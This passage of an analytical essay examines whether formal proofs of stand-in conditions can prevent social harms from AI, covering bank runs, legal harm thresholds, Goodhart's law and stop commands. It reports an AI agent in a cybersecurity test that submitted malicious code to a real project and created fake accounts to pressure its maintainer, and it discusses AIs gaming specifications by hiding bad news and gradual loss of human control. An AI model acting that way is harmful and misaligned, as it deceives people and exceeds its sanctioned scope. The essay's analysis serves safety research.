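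The specifications were less reliable. When the AI models could see the program's code while writing the safety condition, they sometimes left blank a field that the condition referred to. The condition then applied to an empty list, so it was true and ruled nothing out. It still passed all three automatic quality checks, including one designed to catch vacuous specifications. Moon and Varshney report this problem and propose a further check.

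Suppose the bank's AI system can only look up a balance or send a message to one customer at a time, and the policy allows it to message at most 50 customers a day. A proof of this type could show that the system never moves money and never messages more than 50 customers a day. But recipients talk to other customers, who may also withdraw their money. If all 50 recipients withdraw and each withdrawal leads on average to 0.6 more, the total reaches about 125, and the bank probably survives. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total reaches about 500, and the bank probably fails. The proof is correct in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether the bank will survive.

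Moon and Varshney's method covers irreversible financial actions by an agent, but they state that deception and manipulation fall outside it because the policy doesn't interpret what a message means. If a depositor moves money after reading a deceptive message, the transfer doesn't pass through the framework.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to cause harm through a person's decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs used its model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

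AISI (2026) described the most severe case in October. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior. It is more informative about stand-in conditions. The condition "the agent stays inside its sandbox" held throughout. If the maintainer had given in, the decisive event would have been an authorized person accepting a code change, and the project's records would have looked much as they do after an honest change. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical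 barrier".

Other stand-ins would have worked better. Without internet access, the agent couldn't have contacted the maintainer, and AISI now requires a positive reason for granting that access. A check that each account belonged to a different person would have made it harder to invent supporters. The project could also require a machine-checked proof that every change preserves certain security properties. A maintainer who had been deceived about the contributor would then still have reliable information about the code.

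That last measure is a success for the stand-in approach because it replaces a judgment about a stranger's honesty with a fact about a program, but it covers only the properties that someone has written down. Removing internet access isn't an option for an agent whose job is to contribute to public software.

A simpler rule might forbid an AI system to take an action when it recognizes that the action would harm someone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason to distrust such a rule. When they replayed the test in simulation, Mythos 5's answers about harm were a poor guide to its actions. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

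### Stopping a model and staying in control

Engineers can measure one part of control with a clock. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails, much as a train's brakes come on when an air hose breaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines several kinds of protection, including sandboxes, alignment work and monitoring. The stop time makes a clear specification:

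if someone decides at time t to stop a job, its output ends by t + 35 seconds.

The condition measures time from a decision, so it leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. At AISI, the agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the security alert came on 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour, so an instant stop would have saved at most an hour out of about three days. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a case at OpenAI itself, before the company announced Control Room. If noticing and deciding took up most of the 2.5 hours, a faster stop command would have made little difference.

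The specification has another gap. It is satisfied if nobody ever decides to stop anything, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that could happen without any AI system disobeying an order or escaping. The paper, co-written by Ammann, who defends guaranteed safe AI, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, the need weakens, and votes and consumer choices lose much of their influence. The process could become effectively irreversible without any breach of security.

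Suppose a bank's credit committee rejects 20 of the 100 loans that an AI system recommends in January, two in June and none in December. The committee may be rejecting fewer loans because the recommendations have improved, or because it no longer knows enough to question them. The stop command works all year, and in December the committee could still use it to stop the system in 35 seconds. But the staff who used to assess loans may have left by then, so that stopping the system would mean closing the lending department.

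This is a forecast, and voters or regulators may act long before such a process becomes irreversible. A reliable stop command would help them, because they could limit an AI system without first defeating it. But proving that the command works doesn't establish that people still have the knowledge, the alternatives and the will to use it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later in November, describes control in these broader terms, as "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", and a stop time measures a small part of that.

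### How laws define the harm

Legislators have tried both countable and social definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, requiring that a model contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

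Article 5 of the EU AI Act instead bans, among other things, AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this leads them to decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

| Law | Terms that are largely physical | Terms that need social judgment |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, serious injury | Property, value in dollars, a single incident, meaningful human oversight, theft by false pretense, evading the control of a developer or user |
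| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Death, serious injury | Damages to "rights in money or property", meaningful human intervention, conduct that would be a crime if a person did it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | None of the defining terms, although the resulting harm may be physical | Manipulative or deceptive technique, informed decision, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, significant harm |

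Death is the most physical term in these laws, but doctors still apply a legal standard to determine when a person has died. They rarely disagree about the result. Dollars and property can be counted, but they depend on institutions. A bank can lose a billion dollars in market value without any visible change to its buildings or computers. SB 53 also uses social terms to determine which deaths and losses count, because it covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

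SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. A slow loss of influence like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe would not meet this physical condition, because it need not kill or injure anyone. It would probably not count as a catastrophic risk either, since it involves no single incident.

Casualty thresholds make a harm easier to define without making it easier to predict. Anyone can check afterwards whether more than 50 people died. But if the deaths would result from what people do with an AI system's advice, predicting them still requires the same unverified model of people. Legislators can accept this because investigators and courts determine causes afterwards. Under Article 5, a court could hear from a depositor, a bank clerk and expert witnesses about whether the depositor would have closed the account anyway,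 but a verifier needs the answer for every depositor before the system sends its first message.

Companies have to work with both approaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU's code of practice, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks and weapons. It also states that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These precise thresholds are still human choices, and an incident that killed 60 people could pass California's but fall far below OpenAI's.

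### Goodhart's law

The main objection to stand-in conditions is that people and AI systems can satisfy them without avoiding the harm. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American bank Wells Fargo, for example, treated the number of accounts per customer as a sign of a strong relationship and set sales targets for its staff, who responded by opening millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

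The specification W ≤ 300 has this weakness, because the easiest way to guarantee it is to refuse the 301st withdrawal. Greece did something similar in June 2015, when it closed its banks and limited withdrawals from cash machines to 60 euros a day. The limit slowed the run on the banks but severely disrupted the economy. An AI system given this specification as a goal could also meet it by hiding bad news from depositors, which would manipulate the people the specification is meant to protect.

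Digital stand-ins for physical properties can also fail. DNA companies use software that compares orders with known dangerous sequences, although the danger comes from what a molecule does rather than how its sequence is written. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software often missed. After the companies improved the software, it detected about 97 percent of the versions most likely to function like the originals. Allowing only approved sequences would avoid this weakness, but researchers would have to wait for approval whenever they needed a new one.

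Proof doesn't protect against Goodhart's law, because it covers only the stand-in, C. As with the learned network N, even a perfect proof of C doesn't limit how often the harm happens while C holds. Records from before anyone imposed C might show that the harm almost never occurred while C held, but nobody then had a reason to cause the harm while keeping C true.

### What a partial barrier achieves

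Supporters can accept all this and still argue that blocking some routes to harm reduces the risk. The argument is straightforward for accidents. If software faults cause 60 percent of a bank's accidental losses and bad advice causes the other 40 percent, using proofs to eliminate the faults would prevent 60 percent of the losses.

An adversary chooses the route that works best. Suppose an attack through the bank's software would succeed 30 percent of the time, persuading an employee 28 percent, and every other route at most 5 percent. Blocking the software route reduces the adversary's best chance only from 30 to 28 percent. Blocking both routes reduces it to 5 percent. In general, if A is the set of routes, B the set of blocked ones and q(r) the chance that route r succeeds, then

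max q(r) over A without B ≤ max q(r) over A.

A barrier only removes options, so it can't help an adversary who already knew the best route. It can still increase the risk if people trust it and become careless. How much a barrier reduces the risk depends on the best route still open, which for social harms will often be persuasion. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often persuasion would succeed.

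Several barriers protect better than one only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three independent barriers each fail 10 percent of the time, all three will fail together 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose instead that one official holds the keys to all three, and that half of each barrier's failures occur because an AI system has deceived that official. All three will then fail together about 5 percent of the time, or 50 times as often. Giving the keys to officials in different agencies would help, provided the AI system doesn't deceive them all with the same story.

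Partial barriers are most valuable when nearly every way of causing a harm requires a physical step that few people control. Someone who wants to release an engineered virus has to get it made, so a check on DNA synthesizers interferes with many plans, including some that begin with deceiving an employee. Limiting an AI system's computing power could work similarly, because the system can't run without hardware.

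Manipulation has no comparable bottleneck. It can reach a depositor through the bank's app, a search result, a news feed or a worried relative, and closing all of these would also cut the depositor off from honest information. Barriers can do more to limit what the depositor does afterward. For example, a bank could require a day's delay before anyone empties a large savings account. The delay wouldn't show whether someone had deceived the depositor, and it would inconvenience people with good reasons to hurry, but it would give a clerk or a relative time to ask about the withdrawal.
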